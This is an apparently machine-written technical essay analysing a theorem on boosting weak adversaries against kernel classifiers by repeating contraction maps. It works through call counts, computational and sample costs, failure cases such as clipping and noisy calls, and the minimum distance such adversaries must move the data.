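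A space is complete if it has no missing limits. The real line is complete, but the positive numbers alone are not. The map x/2 halves the distance between any two positive numbers, but its only fixed point is 0, which is not positive. For Banach's theorem to apply to a kernel classifier, the feature vectors of the possible inputs must form a complete set. The feature space is always complete, but the vectors Φ(x) may fill only part of it and omit some of their limits. If the inputs are photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1 inclusive and the kernel is continuous, the set of feature vectors is complete.

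Theorem 12 requires none of this. With positives at 4 and negatives at 8, applying x/2 ten times reduces the class distance from 4 to 0.004, whether or not 0 counts as a legitimate input. The two theorems also differ when the map changes between rounds. Suppose the adversary alternates between moving every input halfway towards 0 and halfway towards 2. The distance between any two inputs halves each time, so the classes merge, but the inputs don't converge to a fixed point. In the long run they alternate between values near 2/3 and values near 4/3.

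When Banach's theorem does apply, repeated calls to the adversary move all inputs of both classes toward the same fixed point x*. This erases the differences within each class as well as the difference between the classes, so after enough calls every photograph has nearly the same features, whatever it first showed.

The theorem also provides error estimates that the builder can use to decide when to stop. According to Conrad, the distance from the latest output to x* is at most (1 − η)/η times the length of the latest move. At η = 0.1 this factor is 9. In the worked chain, if the last call moved no input by more than 0.0038 in feature space, every input is within 0.035 of x*. Any two of them are then less than 0.069 apart, and the builder has reached the target without estimating W.

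Watching the outputs this way can save many calls. Conrad's example is the cosine function on the numbers from 0 to 1, where it shrinks every distance to at most 0.8415 times its size. When the iteration starts from 0, the estimate computed in advance guarantees an accuracy of 0.001 after 51 steps, while the estimate based on the latest move guarantees it after 22. A builder can likewise treat Theorem 12's J as an upper limit and stop earlier if the measured class distance is small enough.

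The fixed fraction η matters to both theorems. Conrad gives √(x² + 1) as a map of the real line that brings any two points closer but has no fixed point, because the shrinkage becomes negligible for large numbers.

### Mixing towards a point

The simplest contraction moves every input part of the way towards one chosen point x*:

a(x) = λx + (1 − λ)x*

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original input that is kept. Cranko and colleagues derive this adversary from mixup, a training method that creates new examples by blending randomly chosen pairs of old ones. Their version blends every input with the same x*. The term (1 − λ)x* cancels when one altered input is subtracted from another, so every distance between inputs shrinks to exactly λ times its original size. This corresponds to η = 1 − λ in Theorem 12.

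The paper's Lemma 10 applies this to the set of all such mixes towards a given x*, with λ free to vary. The class distance, measured here between the raw inputs, is λW after one call, so an adversary that chooses λ ≤ δ/W reaches the target δ in one call. At λ = 0, every input becomes x*.

Repeating a mix produces another mix. Two calls give

a(a(x)) = λ²x + (1 − λ²)x*

and J calls give λ^J · x + (1 − λ^J)x*. The 26 repetitions at λ = 0.9 in the worked chain are the same map as one call at λ = 0.0646. A builder who can choose λ freely gains nothing from boosting, because the strong adversary was already in the set.

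If λ is fixed and hidden inside a black box, repetition does help, but the builder may soon be able to do without it. On the number line, a builder who knows that the box mixes towards a point can find both λ and x* from two queries. Suppose the box returns 1 for the input 0 and 1.5 for the input 1. Then λ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and x* = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. The builder can now compute a mix of any strength without calling the box again.

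Boosting is therefore most useful when the builder cannot set the weak adversary's strength or reproduce how it works, and can change the inputs only through it. Someone who can write arbitrary inputs does not need Theorem 12, because they can replace every input with the same fixed picture.

Mixing also shows that the theorem's rate can't be improved in general. It shrinks every distance by exactly the factor λ, so the class distance after J calls equals (1 − η)^J · W, and the target can't be reached in fewer calls than the exact count. But some contractions shrink the class distance much faster than the rate given by their η, especially when the kernel isn't linear.

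With a linear kernel, distances between features are distances between inputs, so Lemma 10 carries over to feature space directly. It may not carry over with other kernels, and whether it does can depend on the choice of x*. For example, under the features (1, x, x²), moving every number halfway towards x* = 2 pushes −1 and 1 further apart. Moving every number halfway towards x* = 0 halves the difference in x and quarters the difference in x², so it shrinks every feature-space distance by at least half.

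With the Gaussian kernel, the guaranteed contraction rate is misleadingly low. Suppose the inputs lie at most 6σ apart, where σ is the kernel's width, and the adversary moves each one halfway towards a point among them. Two inputs 6σ apart have almost unrelated features, and they still do after one call, when they are 3σ apart. Their feature-space distance falls by only 0.56%, so η is about 0.0056. Starting from the largest possible class distance, √2, the exact number of calls this rate requires to reach the target of 0.069 is 540. But 7 calls are enough, because they leave no two inputs more than 6σ/128, or 0.047σ, apart, which puts their features less than 0.047 apart.

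The discrepancy arises because η describes the least favourable pair in the whole input range, and Theorem 12 applies that rate to every call. After the first call, the inputs occupy only half the range, where the same map contracts features much faster. An adversary with a low η can therefore become strong after a few repetitions, and a builder who can measure the class distance along the way would notice.

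### Tests and later work

Neither of the paper's two toy experiments applies a weak adversary repeatedly. The first uses mixing on a line, with the positives centred at 0.2, the negatives at 0.6 and x* at the overall mean. Cranko and colleagues set the mixing weight directly and apply the map once. The class distance there is about 0.4, so 17 calls at λ = 0.9 would bring it below 0.069, as would a single call at λ = 0.17. In the second experiment, on handwritten digits, they optimise the altered images directly, limiting how far each may move. Theorem 12 is therefore supported only by its proof, and neither experiment tests whether useful weak adversaries satisfy its assumption.

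Searches by topic and under both of the paper's titles found no later work that extends or disputes the theorem, though they could have missed a remark in a paper on another subject. The paper by Cranko and colleagues has not attracted much attention. The Australian National University's research portal lists six Scopus citations for it, in an undated count. One paper that cites the work, under its 2018 title, is *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019).

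Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, also connect adversarial harm with transport between the classes. They show that an optimal transport cost determines the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve against an adversary, and they calculate this limit for several real datasets. They study how much harm a given adversary can do rather than how to build a stronger one. Blum et al., in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, strengthen the learner instead of the adversary.

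## What the construction costs

Cranko and colleagues say the construction takes few resources, but they count only calls to the weak adversary. The construction also requires work inside each call, knowledge that black-box access does not supply, and data to check that it has succeeded.

### Calls per input

The builder needs ln(W/δ) / ln(1/(1 − η)) calls, rounded up, or about (1/η) · ln(W/δ) for small η. Cranko and colleagues call the count "linear in the coding size of the Wasserstein distance between class marginals", where the marginals are the input distributions of the two classes. A number's coding size is how many digits it takes to write, which grows with the number's logarithm. The count depends on the ratio W/δ, though their description mentions only W. Each extra binary digit in that ratio means one more halving of the class distance, which takes about 6.6 calls at η = 0.1 and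 69 at η = 0.01.

| Contraction rate η | Calls for W/δ = 100 | Calls for W/δ = 10,000 | Calls for W/δ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 88 | 132 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 917 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 4,603 | 9,206 | 13,809 |

Squaring the target ratio only doubles the count, but dividing η by ten, which means starting from a weaker adversary, multiplies the count by about ten.

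The number of calls is therefore "linear in the coding size" only while η stays fixed. Writing η = 2⁻²⁰ takes about 20 binary digits, but each halving then takes about 727,000 calls, so the count is exponential in the coding size of η. The same thing happens in practice with other contractions. Chen, Li and Yannakakis (2026), in *Quadratic Speedup for Computing Contraction Fixed Points*, discuss problems about games in which the contraction rate is exponentially small in the size of the game, so plain repetition takes exponential time.

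Whether 1/η is too large depends on how long a call takes. Suppose the builder wants W/δ = 100 for 60,000 images and processes them one at a time. With calls of a millisecond, the job takes under 8 hours at η = 0.01 and about 3 days at η = 0.001. With calls of a second, it takes 319 days and almost 9 years. Different images can go through the weak adversary in parallel, but the calls on any one image have to follow one another. An attacker who has a tenth of a second per image and a one-millisecond call can afford 100 calls, so the theorem covers them only if η is at least 0.045. In general, someone who can afford N calls needs η to be at least about ln(W/δ)/N. (This is the guaranteed count. As the Gaussian kernel showed, the true class distance may fall much faster.)

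The factor 1/η comes from repetition, and other black-box methods can avoid it. A builder that can query any point could search directly for the weak adversary's fixed point. In *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026), Chen, Li and Yannakakis study this search for maps on lists of k numbers between 0 and 1, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. To find a point that the map moves by at most t, repetition needs on the order of (1/η) · log(1/t) queries, while their algorithm needs on the order of k · log(1/t), whatever η is. For an image of 784 pixels, ignoring constant factors, their algorithm uses fewer queries only when η is below about 1/784. Choosing the queries also takes time exponential in k, although polynomial-time methods have long existed for Euclidean distance.

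These algorithms probably don't help the builder who most needs Theorem 12, the one who can change inputs only through the weak adversary. They locate the fixed point without moving the inputs there, so that builder still has to make the J calls.

### The work inside each call

In the theorem, each call to the weak adversary counts as one unit, however much computation it takes. A call that blends an 8×8-pixel digit with a fixed picture takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions, so 459 calls take about 59,000 operations, which is negligible.

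The adversary in Cranko and colleagues' digit experiment takes far more computation. They took 100 ones and 100 threes, 12,800 pixel values in all, and searched for altered images that bring the two classes together. The search used a linear-program solver and a gradient-free optimiser, which compares candidate changes without computing slopes. They ran this adversary only once per budget. If a weak adversary ran a search like this at every call, 459 calls would require 459 searches.

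However, the trainer has to compute the altered examples only once for a given dataset, because the repeated map does not depend on the classifier's current weights. Cranko and colleagues note that one can store the examples and use them to train several models. In the usual min-max training, the attack depends on the current classifier, so the trainer has to recompute it as the classifier changes.

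The shortcut for mixing, where two queries on the number line were enough to determine the whole map, also works for any adversary that the builder knows has the form a(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix. For images of 64 pixels, 65 suitable queries determine A and b. The builder can then compose the map with itself to get two repetitions, compose the result with itself to get four, and so on. Nine such steps give 512 repetitions, more than the 459 required, without any further queries to the weak adversary.

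### Comparison with rounds of supervised boosting

Rounds of AdaBoost correspond to calls here, and Schapire (2013), in *Advances in Boosting*, bounds the training error after T rounds. If the weak learner's classifier beats chance by at least γ in every round, so that its error on the current weighting is at most 1/2 − γ, the weighted vote misclassifies at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the training examples. Reducing this bound to 1% at γ = 0.1 takes 231 rounds (ln(100)/0.02 = 230.3, rounded up), while a contraction with η = 0.1 removes 99% of the class distance in 44 calls. At γ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, the figures are 23,026 rounds and 459 calls.

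The gap widens because the boosting bound depends on the square of the edge γ. Each round multiplies that bound by √(1 − 4γ²), roughly 1 − 2γ², whereas each call multiplies the class distance by 1 − η. A vote also has to overcome disagreement among the voters, while successive contractions never cancel each other. If T independent voters are each right with probability 1/2 + γ, the expected lead of the right answer grows like γT and chance fluctuations grow like √T, so the lead becomes reliable only once T reaches about 1/γ².

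γ and η measure different things, so comparing them does not show that adversaries are easier to boost than learners. A contraction must hold for every pair of inputs, while a weak learner can be wrong on many examples.

AdaBoost reweights the examples every round and ends with a weighted vote, in which a classifier with error e gets the weight ½ ln((1 − e)/e), about 0.20 at e = 0.4. The final classifier must store all T classifiers and their voting weights. The strong adversary applies the same map J times, without reweighting or voting, so the builder stores only the map and J. But AdaBoost calls the learner only during training, and afterwards its T classifiers can judge a new example in parallel. The strong adversary has no training phase, so every new input requires another J calls in sequence.

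AdaBoost also measures each classifier's error, so it can track its progress without knowing γ in advance. Its training error reaches zero once the bound falls below one divided by the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this takes 461 rounds. The class distance may never reach zero in a finite number of calls unless η = 1.

Low training error does not settle how AdaBoost does on new examples. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) shows that, for n training examples and weak classifiers from a class of complexity d (its VC dimension), the error on new examples is in the worst case of order

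d · ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/p)/n

where p is the allowed probability of failure. Halving γ thus takes about four times as many examples to keep the first term the same. Theorem 12 has no such term. Its assumption covers every possible input, so its conclusion holds for the true distributions without any training sample.

### What black-box access leaves out

Substituting the condition for ε-defeat, δ ≤ 4εℓ°/L, into the call count shows what the builder must know for balanced classes and a canonical loss with γ_hard = 0:

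J ≥ (1/η) · ln( LW / (4εℓ°) )

The builder chooses ε. The class distance W, the learner's Lipschitz constant L and the blunt predictor's loss ℓ° appear inside the logarithm, so generous guesses for them add few calls. At η = 0.1, overestimating W or L tenfold adds about 22 calls, and overestimating L a millionfold adds about 131. The builder still needs an upper limit on L, because no finite J covers every possible value.

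A mistake about η is more serious. A builder who believes that η is 0.1 stops after 44 calls, expecting to have cut the class distance to 1% of its original size. If η is really 0.05, the theorem guarantees only a cut to about 10%. A builder who has no idea of η can check the outputs after 1, 2, 4, 8 calls and so on, continuing each time from the latest outputs. If 459 calls are enough, the builder stops at 512 at the latest, after ten checks. Not knowing η therefore less than doubles the number of calls, though the builder must also run the checks.

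The builder may not even know which map to use. Only one map in the set has to be contractive, so the theorem guarantees that some map in A^J is strong but doesn't identify it. With 20 candidates, the builder can run each one on a sample and compare the results, which takes 20 times as many calls. An infinite set can't be searched exhaustively this way. Running all the candidates in succession isn't a reliable alternative, because a map that doubles every number undoes one that halves it.

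Checking the outputs also takes the same knowledge of the learner's feature-space distances that the contraction assumption does.

### Checking success from samples

A builder who is sure of η and of an upper limit on W needs no data. Otherwise, the builder needs labelled examples of both classes, even though the repetition does not use labels.

Estimating the class distance takes many examples in high dimension. According to *Statistical optimal transport* (2024), for data in a d-dimensional cube with d ≥ 3, the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of size n and the distribution it came from is at most of order √d · n^(−1/d). No better rate holds in general. The error in the estimated distance between two classes is at most the sum of the two samples' distances from their own distributions. The same rate carries over to feature space when the kernel is Gaussian, because its feature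 map is Lipschitz. At this rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many examples, or about 2 · 10¹⁹ times as many for 64 pixels.

Real data usually vary in fewer directions than they have pixels, and *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* (2026) suggests using this smaller, intrinsic dimension to ease the problem. With an intrinsic dimension of 10, halving the error would still take about a thousand times as many examples. *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that, for squared distances, no estimator can substantially improve on the slow rate in general.

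The construction also requires a lot of computation. *Conditional simulation via entropic optimal transport* (2024) gives a running time of order n³ log n for the exact linear program with n examples per class, and the solver has to store the distance between every positive and every negative. For n = 10,000, that is 100 million distances and, ignoring constant factors, around 10¹³ operations. Interior-point methods that exploit the structure of the problem need on the order of (2n)^(5/2) operations, or about 6 · 10¹⁰ for the same n, but *Log-Averaged Mirror Prox for Fast, Large-Scale Optimal Transport in Linear Space* (2025) notes that they do not parallelise well.

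Sinkhorn's method is the usual alternative. It adds an entropy term that favours spread-out matchings, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a matrix, which suits parallel hardware. *Log-Averaged Mirror Prox* reports that it needs roughly C²n²/t² operations for an error of at most t in the transport cost, where C is the largest distance between two examples. With the Gaussian kernel, C is at most √2, so reaching t = 0.035 with n = 10,000 takes about 2 · 10¹¹ operations. Making t ten times smaller multiplies this by 100.

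The entropy term also makes the estimate less sensitive to dimension. *Distributional Limit Theory* explains that the entropic cost avoids the curse of dimensionality. But that cost differs from W and approaches it only as the entropy term shrinks, so *Geometry-Aware Optimal Transport* describes the curse as shifted into the choice of that term's size.

Against kernel classifiers with limited weights, the builder can avoid these problems by checking the maximum mean discrepancy, which determines the largest score gap such classifiers can achieve. Estimating it takes about 2n² kernel values, or 200 million at n = 10,000, which the builder can add up without storing them or solving an optimisation problem. The estimate's error is of order 1/√n in any dimension. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions,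 no estimator has a better worst-case rate, even on very general input spaces.

An explicit bound from *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) turns this rate into a sample size. For a Gaussian kernel, the estimated average feature vector of one class is, with probability at least 1 − p, within

(2 + √(2 ln(1/p))) / √n

of the true one. In the earlier example, with L = 4 and ε = 0.1, the discrepancy has to be at most 0.069. Suppose the builder repeats the weak adversary until the estimate is half of that, leaving the other half for error. With a 5% chance of failure split between the two classes, about 74,000 examples per class suffice. Ten checks at the same overall confidence take about 99,000.

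Unlike the class distance, the discrepancy can rise from one call to the next. Suppose the kernel is linear, the positives are split evenly between −2 and 2, and the negatives are all at 0. The map a(x) = |x|/2 at least halves every distance, but it moves all the positives to 1 and leaves the negatives at 0, so the discrepancy rises from 0 to 1. A builder who relies on this check should therefore stop at the call count that passed, because the check may fail after further calls.

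The sample sizes above are larger than necessary for an adversary that has worked, because averages are easy to estimate once the outputs are close together. If all outputs lie within 0.1 of one another in feature space, 100 examples per class are typically enough to estimate the discrepancy to within about 0.01.

Closeness also lets the builder check the class distance with relatively few samples. Suppose the builder fixes a point in feature space, then draws 1,000 fresh outputs from each class and finds that all of them lie within 0.03 of it. With 95% confidence for each class, at most 0.3% of that class lies outside this ball. Matching the classes inside the ball adds at most 0.06 per unit of mass to the distance, and with a Gaussian kernel the mass outside adds at most 0.003 · √2. The class distance is then below 0.065, which meets the target of 0.069 in any dimension.

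## When repetition adds little or nothing

Cranko and colleagues motivate their boosting result with adversaries that are weak on average, meaning one call leaves the class distance large. Theorem 12 instead assumes uniform weakness, where one call shrinks every feature-space distance by at least the fraction η.

An adversary that is weak only on average may gain nothing from repetition. The numerical examples in this section are not from the paper. Unless otherwise stated, they use a kernel for which distance in feature space equals distance between the inputs.

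### A map that works only once

Suppose the negatives lie at 0 and the positives at 1, and the adversary clips every number above 0.9 down to 0.9. The first call reduces the distance between the classes from 1 to 0.9. The second call changes nothing, because no input is still above 0.9. For a learner that can use any straight line with slope up to 4, the lowest achievable log loss rises from 0.127 to 0.153 after the first call and stays there however often the builder repeats it.

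Multiplying every input by 0.9 gives the same class distance as clipping after one call, but 26 calls raise the learner's loss to 0.631. So the builder cannot tell from the class distance after one call which kind of adversary they have. The two maps differ on pairs like 0.2 and 0.5, which clipping leaves 0.3 apart and multiplication brings to 0.27 apart. Some ordinary image operations, such as converting a colour photograph to greyscale, also have no further effect when repeated.

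Repetition can even undo the harm. For example, a map might leave numbers below 0.9 unchanged and replace any x between 0.9 and 1, inclusive, with 1.9 − x. The first call moves the positives from 1 to 0.9, and the second moves them back to 1.

A single call can also make an adversary look worse than it is, so a builder who tests only one call would reject some adversaries that work when repeated. The map that sends the point (x, y) to (2y, x/8) doubles the distance between classes at (0, 0) and (0, 1), which helps the learner. But two calls send (x, y) to (x/4, y/4), so over four calls the distance goes from 1 to 2, 0.25, 0.5 and then 0.0625. *T Extended Weakly Contractive, Kannan, and Geraghty Mappings Fixed Points, Equivalences* (2026) has a similar example with functions on the interval from 0 to 1. Integrating two functions once need not bring them closer, but integrating them twice at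 least halves the largest gap between them.

### Shrinking every pair without a fixed rate

The map a(x) = x/(1 + x), on the numbers from 0 to 1, brings any two distinct inputs closer together. It multiplies the distance between x and x′ by 1/((1 + x)(1 + x′)). When both inputs are near 0, this factor is almost 1, so no fixed η works for all pairs.

After J calls, x becomes x/(1 + Jx). If the classes start at 0 and 1, the distance between them after J calls is therefore 1/(1 + J).

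| Target δ | Calls of x/(1 + x) | Calls of x/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 10 |

The two maps do equally well on the first call, since both move 1 to 1/2. After that, each extra decimal place takes three or four more calls with the halving map, but multiplies the total number of calls by about ten with the other map. The other map's total therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, instead of logarithmically, which was why boosting needed so few calls.

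A general formula shows where the logarithm comes from. Powell and Wiesnet (2021), in *Rates of convergence for asymptotically weakly contractive mappings in normed spaces*, discuss maps that reduce any distance t by at least an amount ψ(t), where ψ never decreases as t grows. The rate they report implies that going from W down to δ takes at most

1 + ∫ from δ to W of dt/ψ(t)

calls, rounded up. If ψ(t) = ηt, the integral is (1/η) · ln(W/δ), the count in Theorem 12. For x/(1 + x), ψ(t) is t²/(1 + t), and the integral is dominated by 1/δ. The formula gives 105 calls for δ = 0.01, close to the true 99. *On U-startpoints and U-fixed points in quasi-uniform spaces* (2026) describes the same loss for a wider class of maps, including those that take a distance t to t − t².

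The builder still reaches the goal eventually if the inputs form a compact space, as photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1 inclusive do. Leśniak, Snigireva and Strobin (2020) explain in *Weakly contractive iterated function systems and beyond* that on such a space, a map that shrinks the distance between every pair of points must shrink it by at least some common fraction for all pairs at least δ apart, though the fraction may depend on δ. For the map x/(1 + x), the fraction is δ/(1 + δ), or about 1% when δ = 0.01.

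Without compactness, repeating a map that shrinks the distance between every pair of points may not bring them arbitrarily close. The map x + 1 + 1/(1 + x) brings any two different non-negative numbers closer together but, like Conrad's √(x² + 1), barely contracts the distance between large ones. The inputs 0 and 1 are 0.5 apart after one call and 0.45 apart after two, but they never get closer than 0.35.

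The builder can recover a fixed rate by measuring distance differently, but this doesn't reduce the number of calls needed. Leśniak and colleagues recount a 1967 theorem by Meyers that, under mild conditions, a map whose iterates converge to one point contracts at a fixed rate in some other metric. For x/(1 + x), one such metric is |e^(−1/x) − e^(−1/x′)|, with e^(−1/x) read as 0 at x = 0, and this distance falls by 63% on every call. But the inputs 0 and 0.01 are only e^(−100) apart in this metric, so the builder has to aim for that much smaller target, and the logarithmic count is again 99. The learner's kernel, which the builder cannot change, determines which distance has to be small.

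### Calls that contain errors

Theorem 12 also takes it for granted that each call is exact. Suppose instead that each output may lie up to e away from where it should be, measured in feature space. Two inputs at distance d then come out at most (1 − η)d + 2e apart, and after J calls the guarantee is

class distance ≤ (1 − η)^J · W + (2e/η) · (1 − (1 − η)^J)

Later calls shrink earlier errors but also add new ones, so the guarantee stops improving at 2e/η, which is 0.04 when e = 0.001 and η = 0.05. *A Hitting Time Analysis for Stochastic Time-Varying Functions* (Yekkehkhany, Feng and colleagues, 2023) derives the corresponding limit for one point's distance from the fixed point, which is e/η here. The guarantee has twice that limit because two inputs can err in opposite directions.

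For the earlier learner with L = 4, a class distance of 0.04 guarantees a log loss within about 6% of the blunt predictor's, and further calls can't improve on that. The target of 0.069 is still reachable from W = 1, but takes 69 calls instead of 53.

The limit is more than an artefact of the proof. For example, a weak adversary might move each pixel 5% of the way towards mid-grey (level 128 on the usual scale from 0 to 255) and then round to the nearest whole level, with halves rounded up. When this is repeated, a white pixel stops at 138 and a black one at 119, because rounding cancels any further step. More repetition leaves them 19 levels apart. The formula allows a gap of up to 20, since rounding errs by up to half a level and 2 · 0.5/0.05 = 20.

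Errors that fade are harmless in the long run. Powell and Wiesnet's results cover recursions with an added error term, and the distance tends to zero if that term does.

### Contraction of inputs and contraction of features

As the earlier Gaussian kernel example showed, η can badly understate an adversary's strength. This happens because η measures contraction in feature space, and the problem can be avoided.

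With kernel width σ, two inputs at distance r are √(2 − 2exp(−r²/(2σ²))) apart in feature space. Suppose that no two inputs are more than 3σ apart and that the adversary shrinks every input distance by 10%. A pair at distance 3σ moves to 2.7σ, and its feature-space distance falls by about 0.8%, from 1.406 to 1.396. At that rate, Theorem 12 guarantees a class distance of 0.069 only after nearly 400 calls.

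For nearby inputs, the distance between features shrinks much more, by almost 10%. Stenflo (2012), in *A survey of average contractive iterated function systems*, proves that a rate that holds for nearby pairs holds for all pairs if any two points are joined by a path whose length equals their distance. This is because the path can be cut into short pieces that each shrink at the local rate. Raw inputs in a convex set satisfy the condition. The feature vectors of a Gaussian kernel do not, because they all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, and the distance in Theorem 12 is measured straight through the sphere rather than along its surface.

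The builder can therefore run the proof in input space and convert to features only at the end. The Gaussian feature map is itself Lipschitz:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ

After J calls, the class distance in feature space is at most (1 − η_in)^J · W_in/σ, where W_in is the class distance between the raw inputs and η_in is the contraction rate in input space. With W_in = 3σ and η_in = 0.1, 36 calls are enough to bring this distance down to 0.069 or less.

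This argument also covers maps to which Theorem 12 does not apply, so contraction in the learner's feature space is sufficient for boosting but not necessary. For example, take the features (1, x, x²) and the map that moves every number halfway towards 2. The first call increases the distance between the features of −1 and 1 from 2 to 2.24, so the map isn't contractive for Φ. But each call halves the distance between inputs, and on the numbers from −2 to 2, distances between features are at most √17 times distances between inputs. The features are 1.58 apart after the second call, 0.91 after the third and less than 0.069 after the seventh.

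Some feature maps, such as that of the Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), are not Lipschitz. For this kernel, the feature-space distance is at most the square root of 2‖x − x′‖/σ, which rises steeply when x and x′ are close. Repetition still works, but the square root roughly doubles the number of calls, to 68 in the same example.

### Adversaries that sometimes push inputs apart

Now let the weak adversary be unreliable. On each call it draws a map at random and applies it to all inputs of both classes. With probability p, the map multiplies every distance by at most q, which is below 1. Otherwise it may stretch distances by a factor of up to Q. If the draws are independent, the expected class distance after J calls is at most c^J · W, where

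c = pq + (1 − p)Q

The builder uses the same matching of the two classes throughout, as in the proof of Theorem 12, and averages over the draws. The condition for convergence on average is c < 1, and the cost is again logarithmic. Stenflo states a more general version that averages over any collection of random maps.

Yekkehkhany and colleagues have a fixed-point theorem for this setting, which they call the "Probabilistic Banach Fixed-Point Theorem". They study repeated calculations in which an attacker causes the occasional expansions, so their adversary plays the opposite part from ours. They require

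pq² + (1 − p)Q² < 1

and conclude that, with high probability, the calculation converges to a unique fixed point. They argue that c < 1 would not be enough, because rare expansions can make the variance large.

However, c < 1 is enough to merge two classes. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the class distance exceeds δ is at most the expected distance divided by δ, and the expected distance tends to zero. The squares seem to appear because Yekkehkhany and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which involves the variance.

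The difference matters when expansions are rare but large. Suppose nine calls in ten halve all distances and the tenth multiplies them by Q.

| Q | Average factor per call (c) | Average squared factor | Typical factor per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.625 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 1.825 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 10.45 | 1,000 | 0.85 |

The theorem with squares does not apply at Q = 4, but 17 calls reduce the expected class distance from 1 to below 0.069. The distance itself is below 0.069 in about 98% of runs.

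At Q = 100 the expected distance grows rapidly, yet almost every run eventually merges the classes. Ten typical calls contain nine halvings and one expansion, which together multiply distances by 100/512, or about 0.2. The last column of the table gives the geometric mean of the factors, which is below 1 exactly when the average logarithm of the factor is negative. Stenflo discusses this weaker condition and shows that raising distances to a small enough power turns it into the ordinary average condition. With a power of 0.05, the average factor at Q = 100 is 0.995.

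Other papers relax the requirement in different ways. *Iterated Function Systems* (2022) defines contraction on average over k successive calls, so the random maps need not contract in a single call. Steinsaltz (1999), in *Locally Contractive Iterated Function Systems*, shows that convergence is still possible if contraction in one region makes up for expansion in another. These conditions are all still stronger than average weakness, because none of them allows the maps to leave most pairs unchanged forever, as clipping does.

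If the adversary draws a separate map for each input, the same bound applies to the distributions of the two altered classes. The randomness may also destroy information that a fixed map would preserve.

### Access that would make average weakness enough

Repeated clipping fails because the black box keeps applying the same map after it has stopped changing the inputs. The counterpart of AdaBoost's reweighting would be a box that takes the two classes as transformed so far and returns a map that reduces their current class distance by at least a fraction η. After J rounds, the distance would be at most (1 − η)^J · W, whatever the maps do to other pairs of inputs.

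With such a box, average weakness is enough, provided it holds for every pair of classes that arises during the construction. The builder now needs labelled data and must store all J maps. This condition is weaker than Theorem 12's assumption only if the box can return different maps for different data. If it always returned the same map, requiring average weakness for all possible pairs of classes would amount to Theorem 12's assumption, since each class might consist of a single input.

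Varying a step can add a lot even when repeating it adds nothing. *An iterated random function with Lipschitz number one* (Abrams, Landau and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2003) studies the maps |θ − x|, which fold the number line at θ. A fold never increases a distance, but it preserves the distance between any two inputs on the same side of θ, so it has no contraction rate. On the numbers from 0 to 1, a fold at 0.5 moves everything into the lower half, and further folds at 0.5 only flip that half back and forth. A builder who instead folds at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 halves the interval each time, so after four folds no two inputs are more than 0.0625 apart.

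The folds work even when θ is random. Abrams and colleagues prove that if θ is drawn from a bounded distribution that isn't confined to multiples of a single number, the folds shrink any interval to nothing with probability 1. They bound the speed of convergence only for a special case with two values of θ, so their result gives no general counterpart to the logarithmic count for random θ.

Another possibility is to go beyond the box's output. The builder submits x, observes a(x), and moves the input to

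x + α(a(x) − x)

with α greater than 1. In the clipping example, α = 10 moves the positives from 1 to 0, where the negatives already are, in one step. This exaggerates a movement that the box has made, so it can do nothing for classes at 0 and 0.9, which clipping leaves in place.

Extrapolation can also restore a lost contraction rate. Aitken's method estimates the limit of a sequence from three successive terms. For a(x) = x/(1 + x), it takes x, a(x) and a(a(x)) and returns x/(2(1 + x)). *T Extended Weakly Contractive* lists the resulting map as a contraction that at least halves every distance. Six rounds, or 12 calls, bring classes at 0 and 1 to within 0.01 of each other, while plain repetition takes 99 calls.

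Extrapolation is risky without knowledge of the map, however. The map −0.9x contracts every distance by 10%, so repeating it merges the classes safely, but extrapolating with α = 10 turns it into −18x, which multiplies every distance by 18. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. If the box moves inputs 5% of the way towards a fixed point with an error of up to 0.001, then α = 20 reaches that point in one step with an error of up to 0.02. Two inputs can therefore end up 0.04 apart, the same distance at which repetition stalls.

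A more fundamental problem is that the builder has to be able to write the extrapolated input, and a builder who can write arbitrary inputs doesn't need boosting. If the builder can change inputs only through the box, average weakness is not enough unless the box itself adapts to the data.

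## How far the boosted adversary must move the data

A weak adversary that satisfies Theorem 12 may still be useless to an attacker who has to stay unnoticed. Cranko and colleagues want harmful adversaries "under tight budget constraints", but their theorem limits how many times the weak adversary is called, not how far those calls move an input. If the two classes start far apart, no adversary can merge them with small changes. Repeated contractions often move the data further.

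### The least movement any adversary needs

Suppose an adversary a brings the class distance down from W to δ. Take a positive x and a negative x′, and write d for distance in feature space. The detour from x to a(x), on to a(x′) and back to x′ is at least as long as the direct distance:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, a(x)) + d(a(x), a(x′)) + d(a(x′), x′)

Now average over the matched pairs of the transport plan that is cheapest after the adversary has acted. The left side averages at least W, because W is the smallest average that any plan can achieve. The middle term on the right averages δ. If m_P and m_N are the average distances that the adversary moves the positives and the negatives, then

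m_P + m_N ≥ W − δ

At least one class therefore moves by an average of at least (W − δ)/2. When the classes are equally common, the average move over all inputs is also at least (W − δ)/2.

The proof makes no assumption about how the adversary works, so it holds whether the adversary calls the weak one once, calls it a thousand times or searches directly for the most harmful changes. It also holds for an adversary that knows the labels and treats the two classes differently. Such an adversary can move only the rare class, which lowers the average movement over all inputs, but the rare class then has to move the full W − δ.

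In the chain worked through earlier, W is 1 and the target is 0.069, so the average move is at least 0.47. The example with positives at 1/2 and negatives at −1/2 shows that an adversary can achieve this minimum. Each call multiplies every input by 0.9, and the learner may use slopes up to 4.

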